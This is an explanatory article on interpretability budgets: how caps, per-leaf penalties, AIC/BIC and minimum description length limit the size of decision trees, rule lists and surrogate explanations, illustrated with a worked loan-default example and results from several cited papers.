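# Interpretability budgets: how large a transparent model or an explanation should be allowed to grow

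## What is an interpretability budget?

An interpretability budget is a limit on how complex a model, or an explanation of a model, is allowed to be. The term loosely covers a family of practices and has no standard technical definition. Some machine-learning models are simple enough for a person to read from start to finish, and lenders, hospitals and regulators sometimes want that. Adding detail to such a model usually makes it fit the data more closely, but too much detail makes it unreadable. The data can't show how much detail a reader will tolerate, so the builder has to set the limit on other grounds.

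### Trees, rule lists and surrogates

A transparent model is one whose whole decision procedure a person can read, and the most familiar kind is the decision tree. For example, a small tree for loans might first check whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. If so, it predicts "will default". If not, it checks whether the loan exceeds half a year's income. For smaller loans, it predicts "will repay". For larger ones, it predicts "will default" if the applicant has held their current job for less than a year, and "will repay" otherwise.

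Each question is called a split because it divides the cases, and each end point, where the tree gives its answer, is called a leaf. This tree has three splits and four leaves. Its depth, the largest number of questions on any route from top to bottom, is three.

The same content fits in a rule list, which a person reads from the top until a rule applies: if the applicant missed a payment, predict default; otherwise, if the loan exceeds half a year's income and the job is under a year old, predict default; otherwise, predict repayment. This list has two rules, three conditions and a fallback answer. A third common form is the points score, which adds up points for a few facts about a person. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that medicine and criminal justice use such scores because people can memorise them.

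Now suppose the bank decides with a random forest instead, a model that combines the outputs of hundreds of trees and that nobody can read. An analyst can still run old applications through the forest and train a small tree on the forest's outputs rather than on what the borrowers later did. The small tree is a surrogate, a transparent model that imitates a more complex one to explain it.

A surrogate can be judged separately on accuracy, which is how often its predictions match the true outcomes, and on fidelity, which is how closely it matches the model it explains. Say the forest is right about 170 of 200 applicants, and the surrogate agrees with the forest on 180. Fidelity is then 90 per cent, but the surrogate's accuracy could be anything from 75 to 95 per cent, depending on how many of the 20 disagreements are cases the forest got right. When the outputs are probabilities, fidelity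 can be measured more finely. *BELLATREX* (Dedja, Nakano and colleagues, 2022) explains a forest's prediction with a few of the forest's own rules, and defines fidelity as one minus the distance between the forest's prediction and the rules' prediction. If the forest puts an applicant's risk at 0.30 and the rules average 0.34, fidelity is 0.96.

A surrogate with high fidelity to a bad model is still useful. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), builds a surrogate for one prediction at a time. It runs variations of the case through the complex model and fits a short weighted sum to the outputs, giving the closest variations the most weight. The paper applies LIME to a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and classified 94 per cent of test posts correctly. The explanation of a single post showed weight on words like "Posting"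 and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A surrogate that ignored such words might have made more sense as a classifier, but it would have hidden the model's fault.

Some papers use "fidelity" and "accuracy" interchangeably. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021), for example, uses both words for how well a surrogate matches the complex model, which is fidelity, rather than the original data. A reader who sees a figure of 92 per cent therefore has to check whether the comparison was with the model or the data.

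### Which size?

A budget needs a unit, and there are many to choose from. A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists depth, nodes and leaves for trees, the number of rules and the conditions per rule for rule systems, words or sentences for written explanations, and file size in bytes for almost anything. For models that add up weighted attributes, *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) counts the attributes with non-zero weights, since only these affect the sum. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) adds the number of bits needed to write down some of a model's parameters. Bits can measure a tree and a rule list on the same scale, though the count depends on the encoding.

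The choice of unit matters because two reasonable units can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In a chain-shaped tree with four questions, one answer to each of the first three ends in a leaf and the other leads to the next question, while both answers to the fourth end in leaves. This tree has five leaves and a depth of four. A bushy tree in which every applicant faces exactly three questions has eight leaves and a depth of three. The chain has fewer leaves but is deeper, so a limit of six leaves admits only the chain and a depth limit of three admits only the bushy tree. The ranking by depth also depends on whether depth means the maximum or the average number of questions. If half of the remaining applicants leave the chain at each question, the average applicant there faces fewer than two questions, compared with three in the bushy tree.

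Depth is a weaker unit than the number of leaves. A tree of depth 5 is much easier to understand than one of depth 50, as *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models* (2019) points out, but a tree of depth 5 can have from 6 to 32 leaves. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) treat the number of leaves as the main measure. They cite a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues, who modelled people's ratings of trees and found that trees with fewer leaves were more interpretable. Among trees with the same number of leaves, deeper ones did better than shallower ones, so a depth limit would exclude the trees those people preferred.

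Other units measure the explanation of a single decision instead of the whole model. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* proposes "explanation size", the average number of attributes needed to explain how the tree classified a case. A path that tests only income, first against 20,000 and then against 40,000, counts as one attribute even though it contains two tests.

None of these counts is interpretability itself. Rudin and colleagues treat sparsity, or having few parts, as one component of interpretability among several. They point out that it makes little sense for photographs, because a classifier that looked at only a few pixels would be sparse but no easier to understand. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* goes further and calls interpretability an opinion, so two people judging the same model may disagree. That seems right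 about the word, but counts are still useful because a lender can enforce them on a training program, for example by limiting a decision tree to eight leaves, which it can't do with an opinion.

### Caps and prices

A budget takes one of two forms. A cap is a fixed maximum size, k, and the builder looks for the best-fitting model whose size is at most k. A price sets no maximum. The builder chooses a number λ (lambda) and looks for the model with the lowest value of

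error + λ × size,

so that extra leaves go in only if they lower the error by more than λ apiece. Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, define both forms for trees, one with at most L leaves and one that pays λ for each leaf. For yes/no predictions their best guarantees under a price need an extra adjustment: the penalty has to grow with a power of the number of leaves, and the right power depends on how many cases lie close to the borderline. They suggest that this may be why programs that search for the best possible classification tree tend to use caps.

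Many methods combine a penalty on size with a hard cap. Rudin and colleagues write the general problem of interpretable machine learning as a single formula with a penalty and a hard constraint, and Babbar and colleagues penalize each leaf while also capping depth. A penalty keeps out leaves that add little, but it doesn't limit the total, so a tree can still have two hundred leaves if the data justify them. A cap sets that limit, and the penalty excludes useless leaves that would fit under it. Formally, a cap is an extreme kind of penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, write LIME's limit of K words as a penalty of zero up to K and infinity beyond it.

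In practice the number is often just a default. *TreeSurrogate function*, the manual page for a piece of surrogate-fitting software, gives a maximum depth of 2 "to improve interpretability", or at most four leaves. The terms also vary. Xu and colleagues write of a "hard cap" and a "fixed budget of leaves", and Babbar and colleagues of a "depth budget", while Ribeiro and colleagues use "budget" for the number of explanations a person is willing to look at. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the cap K applies by default to each of three families of features separately, so a K of 10 can leave 30 features in the model unless a stricter setting limits the total to 10.

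### The trade-off curve

For any unit of size there is a trade-off curve, which gives the best accuracy or fidelity attainable at each size. Bohanec and Bratko (1994), in *Trading Accuracy for Simplicity in Decision Trees*, worked one out for a question from chess: given a white king, a white rook and a black king on the board with White to move, is the position legal? A tree with 11 leaves answers correctly for all 262,144 positions. They then looked for the best version of that tree at every smaller size. Four leaves are enough for 98.45 per cent of positions and five for 99.57 per cent, so the last six leaves together account for less than half a percentage point. (Since the full tree is known to be correct, accuracy and fidelity coincide here.)

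A cap picks a point on this curve directly, whereas the point a size penalty picks depends on the curve's slope. When the curve is uneven, no penalty can pick some of its points. Here is a small invented curve for a loan decision tree, with the total a builder would minimise at three different penalty rates.

| Leaves | Errors per 1,000 applicants | Total at 5 per leaf | Total at 30 per leaf | Total at 70 per leaf |
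|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 210 | 260 | **340** |
| 3 | 180 | 195 | 270 | 390 |
| 4 | 100 | 120 | **220** | 380 |
| 5 | 90 | **115** | 240 | 440 |

As the penalty per leaf rises, the lowest total moves from five leaves to four and then to two, skipping three. Three leaves beat two only if the penalty is below 20 errors per leaf, because that is all the third leaf saves, and three beat four only if the penalty is above 80. No penalty meets both conditions, so a lender whose form has room for exactly three outcomes can get the three-leaf tree by capping the number of leaves but not by setting a penalty.

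Curves take this shape when one question is of little use without another. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) give an exact example in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, though their budget instead limits the share of difficult cases that a tree may hand over to an unreadable model. In a data set of seven points, the right answer is "yes" exactly when two features agree, which no single split can capture. With a cap of three points handed over, the best one-split tree makes two errors. If a penalty for handing over points replaces the cap, the best tree that still hands over at most three makes three errors, whatever the size of the penalty. In larger data sets of the same design, the gap approaches a quarter of all cases. They also found that the gap is much smaller or absent in many randomly generated data sets, and they regard a penalty as a reasonable choice when the best tree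 under a cap is too hard to compute.

A penalty per leaf can be a coarse control on tree size, even where it misses nothing outright. Bohanec and Bratko pruned a small illustrative tree to every size from 14 leaves down to one, except two leaves, which was impossible. The standard pruning method, which uses a penalty per leaf, produced only trees with 12, 4, 3 and 1 leaves. Someone who raises the penalty slowly, aiming for about eight leaves, sees the tree drop from 12 leaves to 4.

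### The lending example

Suppose that 1,000 past applicants fell into the loan tree's leaf for people with no missed payment and a modest loan, and that 100 of them defaulted. The lender has 30 further yes/no attributes on file, any of which could split this leaf in two. Split A isolates 40 applicants, of whom 16 defaulted, and split B isolates 10, of whom 4 defaulted. Both groups have a default rate of 40 per cent, four times the rate of the leaf as a whole.

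Neither split changes the number of errors. Most people repaid even in the isolated groups, so "will repay" is still the best single prediction for every group, and it is wrong about the same 100 people as before. The splits do improve the estimate of risk, and log-likelihood measures that improvement. Suppose the undivided leaf predicts a 10 per cent chance of default and a 90 per cent chance of repayment. It then assigns a probability of 0.1 to the actual outcome for each defaulter and 0.9 for each person who repaid. Multiplying all thousand of these gives the probability of the whole record. The product is extremely small, so statisticians add up the logarithms instead. For the undivided leaf the sum is 100 × ln 0.1 + 900 × ln 0.9, or about −325.1, where a value closer to zero is better.

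| Group | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided leaf | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | −325.08 |
| Split A, isolated group | 40 | 16 | 40% | −26.92 |
| Split A, everyone else | 960 | 84 | 8.75% | −284.85 |
| Split B, isolated group | 10 | 4 | 40% | −6.73 |
| Split B, everyone else | 990 | 96 | 9.7% | −315.19 |

The two parts of split A add up to about −311.8, a gain of 13.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 19.2 bits. Those of split B add up to about −321.9, a gain of 3.2 nats, or 4.6 bits. The record is therefore roughly 600,000 times as probable under split A's two default rates as under the single rate of 10 per cent, and about 24 times as probable under split B's. The groups isolated by the two splits have the same default rate, so nearly all of the difference comes from A's group being four times as large.

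Many standard tree-growing programs already use a form of this quantity. They choose splits by how much they reduce entropy, a measure of how mixed a leaf is. Schwartz and colleagues show that a leaf's entropy equals its average loss per case when the loss is the negative logarithm used here, so the reduction in entropy multiplied by the 1,000 applicants equals the gain in log-likelihood.

These ratios overstate how well both splits predict, because the default rates come from the same people whose outcomes they are used to predict. A split can never lower the log-likelihood of the data used to build the tree, and even a split on an attribute unrelated to repayment will usually raise it a little. A builder who accepted every gain would keep splitting until the attributes ran out. To stop sooner, the builder needs a growth rule, which is any test for deciding whether to add, keep or remove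 a split. Different growth rules give different results for A and B.

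## How does a price on complexity decide whether a model may grow?

Under a price on complexity, a split stays in a tree if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. The builder still has to decide how to measure the fit and when to make this comparison, and either choice can change whether a split stays.

The best-known method, CART, is named for the initials of the 1984 book it comes from, *Classification and Regression Trees* by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. CART applies the test only after growing a tree that is far too large. It then prunes the tree from the bottom up, replacing splits with leaves.

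### Pruning a tree

CART measures fit differently in the two stages. While the tree is growing, it usually picks splits by the Gini index, which, like entropy, is low when nearly everyone in a leaf has the same outcome. Error counts can miss useful differences between splits. Goldstein and Buja (2013), in *Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees*, give an example with 70 cases of one class and 30 of another. One split produces groups of 45 and 0 and of 25 and 30. A second produces groups of 60 and 15 and of 10 and 15. Both leave 25 errors, but the first scores better on the Gini index and produces a group that needs no more splitting, since all 45 of its cases are in one class.

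For pruning, CART normally goes back to counting errors. It looks for the version of the large tree with the lowest value of

errors + α × leaves,

where α (alpha) is CART's symbol for the price per leaf. Suppose a lender has grown the loan tree on 2,000 past applicants, with one extra question for people who missed a payment: have they paid it since?

| Leaf | Applicants | Defaults | Prediction | Errors |
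|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment, since paid | 150 | 70 | repay | 70 |
| Missed a payment, still unpaid | 250 | 170 | default | 80 |
| No missed payment, modest loan | 1,000 | 100 | repay | 100 |
| No missed payment, larger loan, job under a year | 200 | 140 | default | 60 |
| No missed payment, larger loan, longer in the job | 400 | 110 | repay | 110 |

The tree makes 420 errors in all. For each split, CART works out how many errors it would add by replacing the split, and everything below it, with a single leaf. It divides that by the number of leaves saved:

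(errors as a single leaf − errors of the branch) ÷ (leaves in the branch − 1).

Without the "since paid" question, the tree would predict default for all 400 people who missed a payment and make 160 errors there instead of 150. That question prevents 10 errors with one extra leaf. The job question prevents 80, also with one extra leaf. The loan-size question has three leaves below it, and replacing them with a single "will repay" leaf would raise the errors from 270 to 350, or 40 for each of the two leaves removed. The top question and those below it together prevent 170 errors with four extra leaves, or 42.5 per leaf.

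The split with the lowest figure is the weakest link, and CART removes it as soon as α reaches that figure. Here CART removes the "since paid" question first, at 10, and then recalculates the figures. It next removes the loan-size question, along with the job question, at 40. It removes the last split at 80.

| Leaves | Errors | Best when α is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 420 | below 10 |
| 4 | 430 | 10 to 40 |
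| 2 | 510 | 40 to 80 |
| 1 | 590 | above 80 |

Each tree in this sequence is a cut-down version of the one before, so the lender gets the best pruning for every possible price in one pass. No price produces a tree with three leaves, because a whole branch can become the weakest link and be removed in one step. The jump from 12 leaves to 4 in Bohanec and Bratko's example has the same cause.

The loan-size question shows why CART grows the tree before applying the complexity penalty. The question saves no errors by itself, because "will repay" is the best prediction for both modest and larger loans. If the lender applied the penalty to each split during growth, any positive penalty would rule out this question, and the tree would never reach the job question, which saves 80 errors. Pruning evaluates the two splits together and keeps them until α reaches 40. Balcan and Sharma (2024), in *Learning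 accurate and interpretable decision trees*, note that growing a large tree and pruning it tends to work better than stopping growth at the smaller size.

### Where the price comes from

The largest tree always has the fewest errors on the data used to build it, so those data can't set α. CART uses cross-validation instead. The lender divides the 2,000 applicants into ten groups, grows and prunes a tree on nine of them, counts its errors on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group. Following the 1984 book, the lender would represent the range from 10 to 40 by testing its geometric mean, 20 errors per leaf, or 1 per cent of the cases.

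Suppose the error rates in these tests are 22.2 per cent for the price that gives five leaves, 22.6 for four, 26.0 for two and 29.5 for one. Five leaves give the lowest rate, but only by 0.4 points, and an error rate measured on 2,000 people has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The book therefore suggests the one-standard-error rule, which selects the smallest tree whose error rate is within one standard error of the lowest. The limit here is 23.1 per cent, so the lender takes the tree with four leaves.

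The threshold of one standard error is a convention, and it favours the smaller tree more than the statistics alone justify. Both trees are tested on the same applicants and classify only a few of them differently, so the difference between their error rates is usually less uncertain than either rate. The rule makes most sense as a mild preference for simplicity that the lender chooses in advance.

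Balcan and Sharma study how to learn α from many related data sets, such as the records of a bank's different branches, so that it works well on the next one. They prove that the number of data sets needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the unpruned tree. This is because the pruned tree changes only a few times as α rises, as the table above shows, so there are few distinct results to compare on each data set. The number needed to get within ε of the best α's error rate also grows with 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many data sets. In their experiments, the best α differed from one data set to another, which is a reason not to rely on a software default.

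They also separate two prices that are easy to confuse. The price α goes into the training formula, and its purpose is to reduce errors on new cases. If a larger tree predicts better, cross-validation will choose a low α and the tree will be large. A second price, η (eta), goes into the score by which the lender judges the finished tree:

error on new cases + η × leaves.

At η = 0.01, the lender would accept one more error per hundred applicants to remove one leaf. Balcan and Sharma show how to learn α, along with the rule for choosing splits, to get the best score for a given η. They don't learn η, because it reflects how much the lender values a short tree, which loan records don't show.

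### Searching all the trees

A pruned tree contains only splits that CART chose while growing the full tree. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) point out in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that CART never goes back to revise a split, so a poor choice near the top can take many more splits to repair. For Monk 2, a standard test problem, Rudin and colleagues compare a 16-leaf CART tree with a 9-leaf tree that has the best possible balance of errors and leaves.

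To find trees like the second one, a program has to search all possible models for the one with the lowest error plus λ per part. CORELS does this for rule lists. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which introduced CORELS, measures error as a share of the cases and adds λ for each rule, not counting the fallback answer. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct the predictions for more than 1 per cent of the cases. CORELS found a list of three rules for predicting whether people in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. The list predicts reoffending for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts that everyone else will not reoffend. Angelino and colleagues report that such lists are about as accurate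 on the Broward County data as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score.

CORELS can search the possible lists without scoring each one. It builds lists from the top and keeps track of the lowest total so far. Rules added at the bottom of a list can't undo the errors of the rules above them. So if those errors plus λ per rule already exceed the lowest total, the program can discard the list and every longer list that starts the same way.

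The price also excludes small leaves before any search begins. Take a leaf that covers a share s of the data. Delete the question directly above it, and let the leaf's cases follow the other answer. Everybody else gets the same prediction as before. In the worst case, the tree used to be right about all of the leaf's cases and is now wrong about all of them, which raises the error by s. The tree has one leaf fewer, which lowers the penalty by λ. So

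new total ≤ old total + s − λ.

If λ is greater than s, the new total is lower than the old one, so the tree with the leaf can't have been the best. A leaf that covers less than λ of the data can never appear in the best tree, however accurate it is. Angelino and colleagues prove the same for rules by deleting a rule from a list. They then tighten the result by showing that the deletion can add errors only on cases the rule got right, so each rule in the best list has to be right about at least λ of all the data. The limit on leaf size is a problem for small groups of borrowers. At λ = 0.01, a lender with 100,000 past applicants can't give a group of 900 its own leaf, even if all 900 defaulted.

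A penalty of λ per rule also implies a loose cap on the number of rules. A list with no rules, only a fallback answer, is wrong about at most half the cases, so a list whose penalty alone exceeds one half can't be the best. The best list therefore has at most 1/(2λ) rules. For λ = 0.01 the cap is 50 rules, whereas Angelino and colleagues take about 10 as the most an interpretable list should have.

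Hu and colleagues extended the method to trees in a program called OSDT. A split in the best tree has to cut the error by more than λ, unless further splits below it make up the shortfall. The loan-size question above is such a case, and a full search will find it without first growing an oversized tree.

Finding the best tree is hard because there are so many to search. With only 20 yes/no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth up to four, according to a count cited in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026). In 2021 Rudin and colleagues wrote that the best programs could handle up to thousands of cases and tens of yes/no features in about ten minutes. In 2025 Babbar and colleagues made the search more than a hundred times faster with almost no loss of quality. Their program, SPLIT, searches thoroughly near the top of the tree but chooses the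 splits near the leaves one at a time, as CART does, because this shortcut does little harm there.

PRAXIS, a program by Heile and colleagues, looks for nearly all the trees whose total is close to the lowest, so that a user can choose among them. With λ at 0.02 and depth limited to five, it took 40 minutes on 11 million cases with 84 features, and 35 seconds on 5,000 cases with 472 features. It doesn't prove that its top tree is the best, but Heile and colleagues compared it with a slower program that does. At λ = 0.02, PRAXIS found the best tree in all 50 comparisons, even in its quickest setting. In that setting it missed two at λ = 0.01 and three at λ = 0.005, by tiny margins, but with a slightly wider search it missed none.

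These programs require yes/no features, so the user must first turn a number such as income into a set of thresholds. *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović, 2026) uses the numbers directly, which makes the search far larger. The paper compares 18 ways of ordering the search, with a 15-minute limit for each run. At the larger depth limits, all 18 orderings ran out of time on almost every data set, although the best of them still found good trees early.

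A full search seems worth the effort. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) found that full searches give smaller and more accurate trees than CART-style methods on average, and that this advantage doesn't shrink as the data grow. It also found that tuning is essential, so a lender who searches every tree still needs a good price on complexity. A full search also makes that price easier to interpret. When CART drops a split, an earlier choice may be the reason, but a proven best tree leaves out a split only because no tree that includes it has a lower total of error plus the price on complexity.

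### AIC and BIC

Statisticians have long charged for complexity in a different currency. Hirotugu Akaike's information criterion (AIC) dates from the early 1970s, and Gideon Schwarz published the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in 1978. Both measure fit by log-likelihood and charge for each parameter, meaning each number that the builder estimates from the data. For k parameters and n cases, textbooks usually write them as

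AIC = 2k − 2 × log-likelihood,

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × log-likelihood,

and the model with the lowest value wins. Dividing by two turns them into prices: 1 nat per parameter for AIC and ½ ln n nats for BIC. In a tree that gives a default rate at each leaf, every leaf has one parameter, so each split adds one.

AIC's penalty corrects for a model's tendency to fit the data it was built on better than new data. On average, a useless parameter raises the log-likelihood of the data used to fit it by half a nat and lowers that of new data by about as much. The log-likelihood on the fitting data is therefore about one nat too high for each parameter.

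BIC approximates the probability of the data under a model, averaged over all the values its parameters might take before fitting. With more cases, a narrower range of values fits the data well, so an extra parameter lowers the average more. The penalty for each extra parameter therefore rises from 2.3 nats at 100 cases to 3.45 at 1,000.

AIC is a lenient rule for growing trees. By luck, a useless yes/no attribute gains more than one nat, enough to pass, about 16 per cent of the time, so a lender who tries 30 of them can expect four or five to pass. Neither criterion penalizes picking the attribute out of 30, but description length can, by counting the bits needed to specify which one was picked.

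### Charging for new features

Every price so far treats all splits as equally hard to read. Goldstein and Buja argue that a repeat question about one feature is easier than a question about a new one, because a reader can merge "above 14.4" and "above 19.85" into a single condition. They therefore charge k for a split on a feature that the branch hasn't used yet, and nothing for a split on one that it has. (This k is a price on a scale from 0 to 1, where the gain from a split is its proportional improvement in fit.)

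They tried this on a well-known data set of Boston house prices. The ordinary CART tree uses up to five features on the way to a leaf, while the penalised tree never uses more than three. One of its leaves covers areas where homes average fewer than 5.85 rooms and the measure of lower-status residents is between 11.69 and 14.4. They set k to 0.27, the highest value that kept the tree's squared error within 10 per cent of the ordinary tree's. Raising k to 0.4 gave a simpler tree, based mostly on the size of homes, but it explained only 67 per cent of the variation in price, compared with 80 per cent for the ordinary tree.

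The penalty can leave a tree nearly as accurate because other splits are often almost as good as the best one. Goldstein and Buja quote the 1984 book's remark that, with noisy data, the choice between such splits is "almost random". If so, a builder loses little by choosing the one that is easiest to explain. The 10 per cent tolerance works like the one-standard-error rule, but the builder sets it by judging readability, without estimating noise. For yes/no features, the penalty is the same for every split, since there is no reason to split on the same feature twice in a branch.

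### The lending example

Neither split A (40 applicants, 16 defaults) nor split B (10 applicants, 4 defaults) changes the number of errors, so if fit is measured by errors, neither passes at any positive price. Split A could still be justified by a further split below it. If another attribute perfectly separated the 16 defaulters in its group from the 24 people who repaid, the two splits together would add two leaves and save 16 errors, or 8 per leaf.

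The verdict changes if a missed default counts for more than a wrong refusal. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduces GOSDT, a successor to OSDT that keeps the same penalty per leaf but accepts other measures of fit, such as weighted accuracy. If each missed default counts as four errors, flagging A's group removes 64 weighted errors and adds 24. The net reduction of 40 is 0.031 of the total weight of 1,300 (400 for the defaulters and 900 for the rest). Another measure is AUC, the chance that the tree ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid, with ties counting as half. Split A raises it from 0.5 for the undivided leaf to 0.567.

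| Measure of fit | Gain from A | Gain from B | Price of the extra leaf | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0 | 0 | anything above 0 | neither |
| Errors, missed defaults counting four times | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.01 | A |
| Ranking (AUC) | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.01 | both |
| Log-likelihood, AIC | 13.3 nats | 3.2 nats | 1 nat | both |
| Log-likelihood, BIC | 13.3 nats | 3.2 nats | 3.45 nats | A |

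Now suppose that the tree is a surrogate for a model that refuses all 40 of A's applicants and accepts the other 960. An error is then a disagreement with the model, so it no longer matters that 24 of the 40 repaid. Split A removes 40 disagreements out of 1,000 and passes at any λ below 0.04. No leaf covering 4 per cent of the data can pass at a higher λ. Split A therefore fails when the tree predicts repayment but passes when the tree explains the lender's model.

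The 0.04 is a share of this leaf alone. The leaf holds half of the 2,000 applicants in the pruning example, so the limit for the whole tree would be 0.02. Babbar and colleagues make this conversion whenever their program works on part of a tree, so a λ of 0.01 for the whole tree becomes 0.02 inside a leaf with half the cases. Without the conversion, the number of errors an extra leaf must correct to justify its penalty would change from branch to branch.

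BIC and a fixed λ also respond differently to more data. With ten times as many applicants in the same proportions, split B would isolate 100 people, 40 of whom defaulted. Its gain in log-likelihood would grow tenfold, to about 32 nats, while BIC's penalty would rise only from 3.45 to 4.6, so B would pass. Its gain in weighted accuracy would stay at 0.008, so it would still fail at a λ of 0.01. Under BIC a tree can keep growing as records accumulate, because BIC only tests whether a pattern is real. A lender who wants the tree to stay readable needs a λ fixed as a share of the cases, or a cap on the tree's size.

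## How does minimum description length choose a model's size?

The minimum description length principle (MDL) measures a model's size and its fit in the same unit. Jorma Rissanen of IBM proposed it in 1978. Among the models available, the builder chooses the one with the lowest value of

bits needed to state the model + bits needed to state the data with the model's help.

A larger tree takes more bits to describe, but if its extra splits reflect real patterns, it saves even more bits in describing the data. Since both lengths are in bits, the builder can add them without first deciding how many errors an extra leaf must prevent to justify including it. Rissanen expected the method to size decision trees without "the usually needed fudge factors", and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) still describes MDL as picking "the unique balance" between simplicity and fit. But the balance is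 unique only after the builder has chosen one of the many ways to encode trees and data in bits.

### Sending the missing column

Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, applied the principle to decision trees by imagining a communication problem. Two people have the same table of cases, but the receiver's copy lacks the column that gives each case's class. The sender has to supply that column in as few bits as possible. With two classes, sending it directly takes one bit per case. Alternatively, the sender can describe a tree with a default class at each leaf, then list the exceptions, which are the cases whose class differs from their leaf's default. The receiver knows every case's attributes, so they can run the cases through the tree and fill in the column, using the list to correct the exceptions. The best tree is the one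 with the shortest combined length of tree description and exceptions.

To list the exceptions in a leaf of n cases, the sender first states their number, k, and then says which cases they are. If k can be at most b, it has b + 1 possible values, and stating it takes lg(b + 1) bits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k cases out of n, so identifying the right set takes lg C(n, k) bits more. The exceptions therefore cost

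L(n, k, b) = lg(b + 1) + lg C(n, k).

With two classes, b is half the number of cases in the leaf, rounded down, because the default is the more common class. A leaf of 40 cases takes 4.4 bits to encode if it has no exceptions. With 16 exceptions it takes 40.3 bits, slightly more than the 40 bits needed to send the class of each case separately.

The sender describes the tree from the top down, finishing each branch before starting the next. It writes each split as a 1 followed by the name of its attribute, and each leaf as a 0 followed by its default class. Naming one of m available attributes takes lg m bits. Turning a leaf into a yes/no split therefore adds lg m + 3 bits: lg m for the attribute, and one each for the split's marker, the extra leaf's marker and that leaf's default class.

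Quinlan and Rivest apply minimum description length to a table of 14 Saturday mornings, each labelled suitable or unsuitable for an unnamed activity. A tree with five leaves classifies all 14 correctly. Describing the tree takes 18.2 bits and stating that no leaf has exceptions takes another 5.6, for a total of 23.8. Listing the 14 labels directly takes only 14 bits. The best tree by this measure is a single leaf that always predicts "suitable", because 14 cases are too few to justify even one split.

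### The lending example in bits

The lender's undivided leaf has 1,000 applicants and 100 exceptions, the people who defaulted.

| Group | Applicants | Exceptions | Bits to state the number | Bits to identify them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided leaf | 1,000 | 100 | 9.0 | 464.4 | 473.4 |
| Split A, isolated group | 40 | 16 | 4.4 | 35.9 | 40.3 |
| Split A, everyone else | 960 | 84 | 8.9 | 406.5 | 415.4 |
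| Split B, isolated group | 10 | 4 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| Split B, everyone else | 990 | 96 | 9.0 | 450.2 | 459.1 |

Split A shortens the list of exceptions by 17.7 bits, and split B shortens it by 4.0. Either split adds lg 30 + 3 = 7.9 bits to the tree, where lg 30 is the number of bits needed to identify one of the lender's 30 attributes. Split A therefore passes because it shortens the total description by 9.8 bits, and split B fails because it lengthens the total by 3.9.

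The savings are a little smaller than the gains in log-likelihood, which were 19.2 and 4.6 bits, because the sender must state a separate number of exceptions for each new leaf. The lg 30 term, which AIC and BIC lack, penalizes picking one attribute out of many. It grows slowly with the number of attributes. With 1,000 attributes it would be 10 bits instead of 4.9, and A would still pass.

The method also implies a minimum size for a group. At a default rate of 40 per cent, isolating 15 applicants saves too little (6.2 bits), while isolating 20 saves just enough (8.3 bits).

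### A weight on the exceptions

Quinlan and Rivest compared their method with C4, Quinlan's own tree-growing program, using pessimistic pruning, which adds an allowance to the error counts before deciding what to cut. They built trees on two thirds of each data set and counted errors on the rest. They also tried giving the exceptions extra weight, by minimising

tree bits + c × exception bits.

Setting c to 2 has roughly the same effect as entering every case in the table twice. The results below, for five of the six data sets, give the number of leaves followed by the error rate.

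| Data set | C4 | MDL, c = 1 | MDL, c = 2 | MDL, c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypo | 11; 0.55% | 11; 0.6% | 15; 0.6% | 19; 0.5% |
| Discordant | 13.6; 1.25% | 15; 1.9% | 23; 1.8% | 31; 1.1% |
| LED | 56; 28.1% | 83; 26.9% | 93; 27.0% | 95; 27.0% |
| Endgame | 62.6; 13.6% | 15; 17.9% | 35; 11.5% | 71; 12.0% |
| Prob-Disj | 42.6; 14.9% | 17; 20.5% | 45; 13.5% | 69; 13.0% |

On the sixth data set, Credit, plain MDL gave 14 leaves and 17.4 per cent errors, while C4 gave 32.5 leaves and 16.1 per cent errors. C4's sizes are averages over several trees.

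Plain MDL did worst on Endgame and Prob-Disj, where its trees were far smaller than C4's and made many more errors. Quinlan and Rivest thought these trees were probably too small, and suspected that their codes still used more bits than necessary. A wasteful code for trees overstates the bits each split adds, so the trees come out too small, whereas a wasteful code for exceptions makes them too large.

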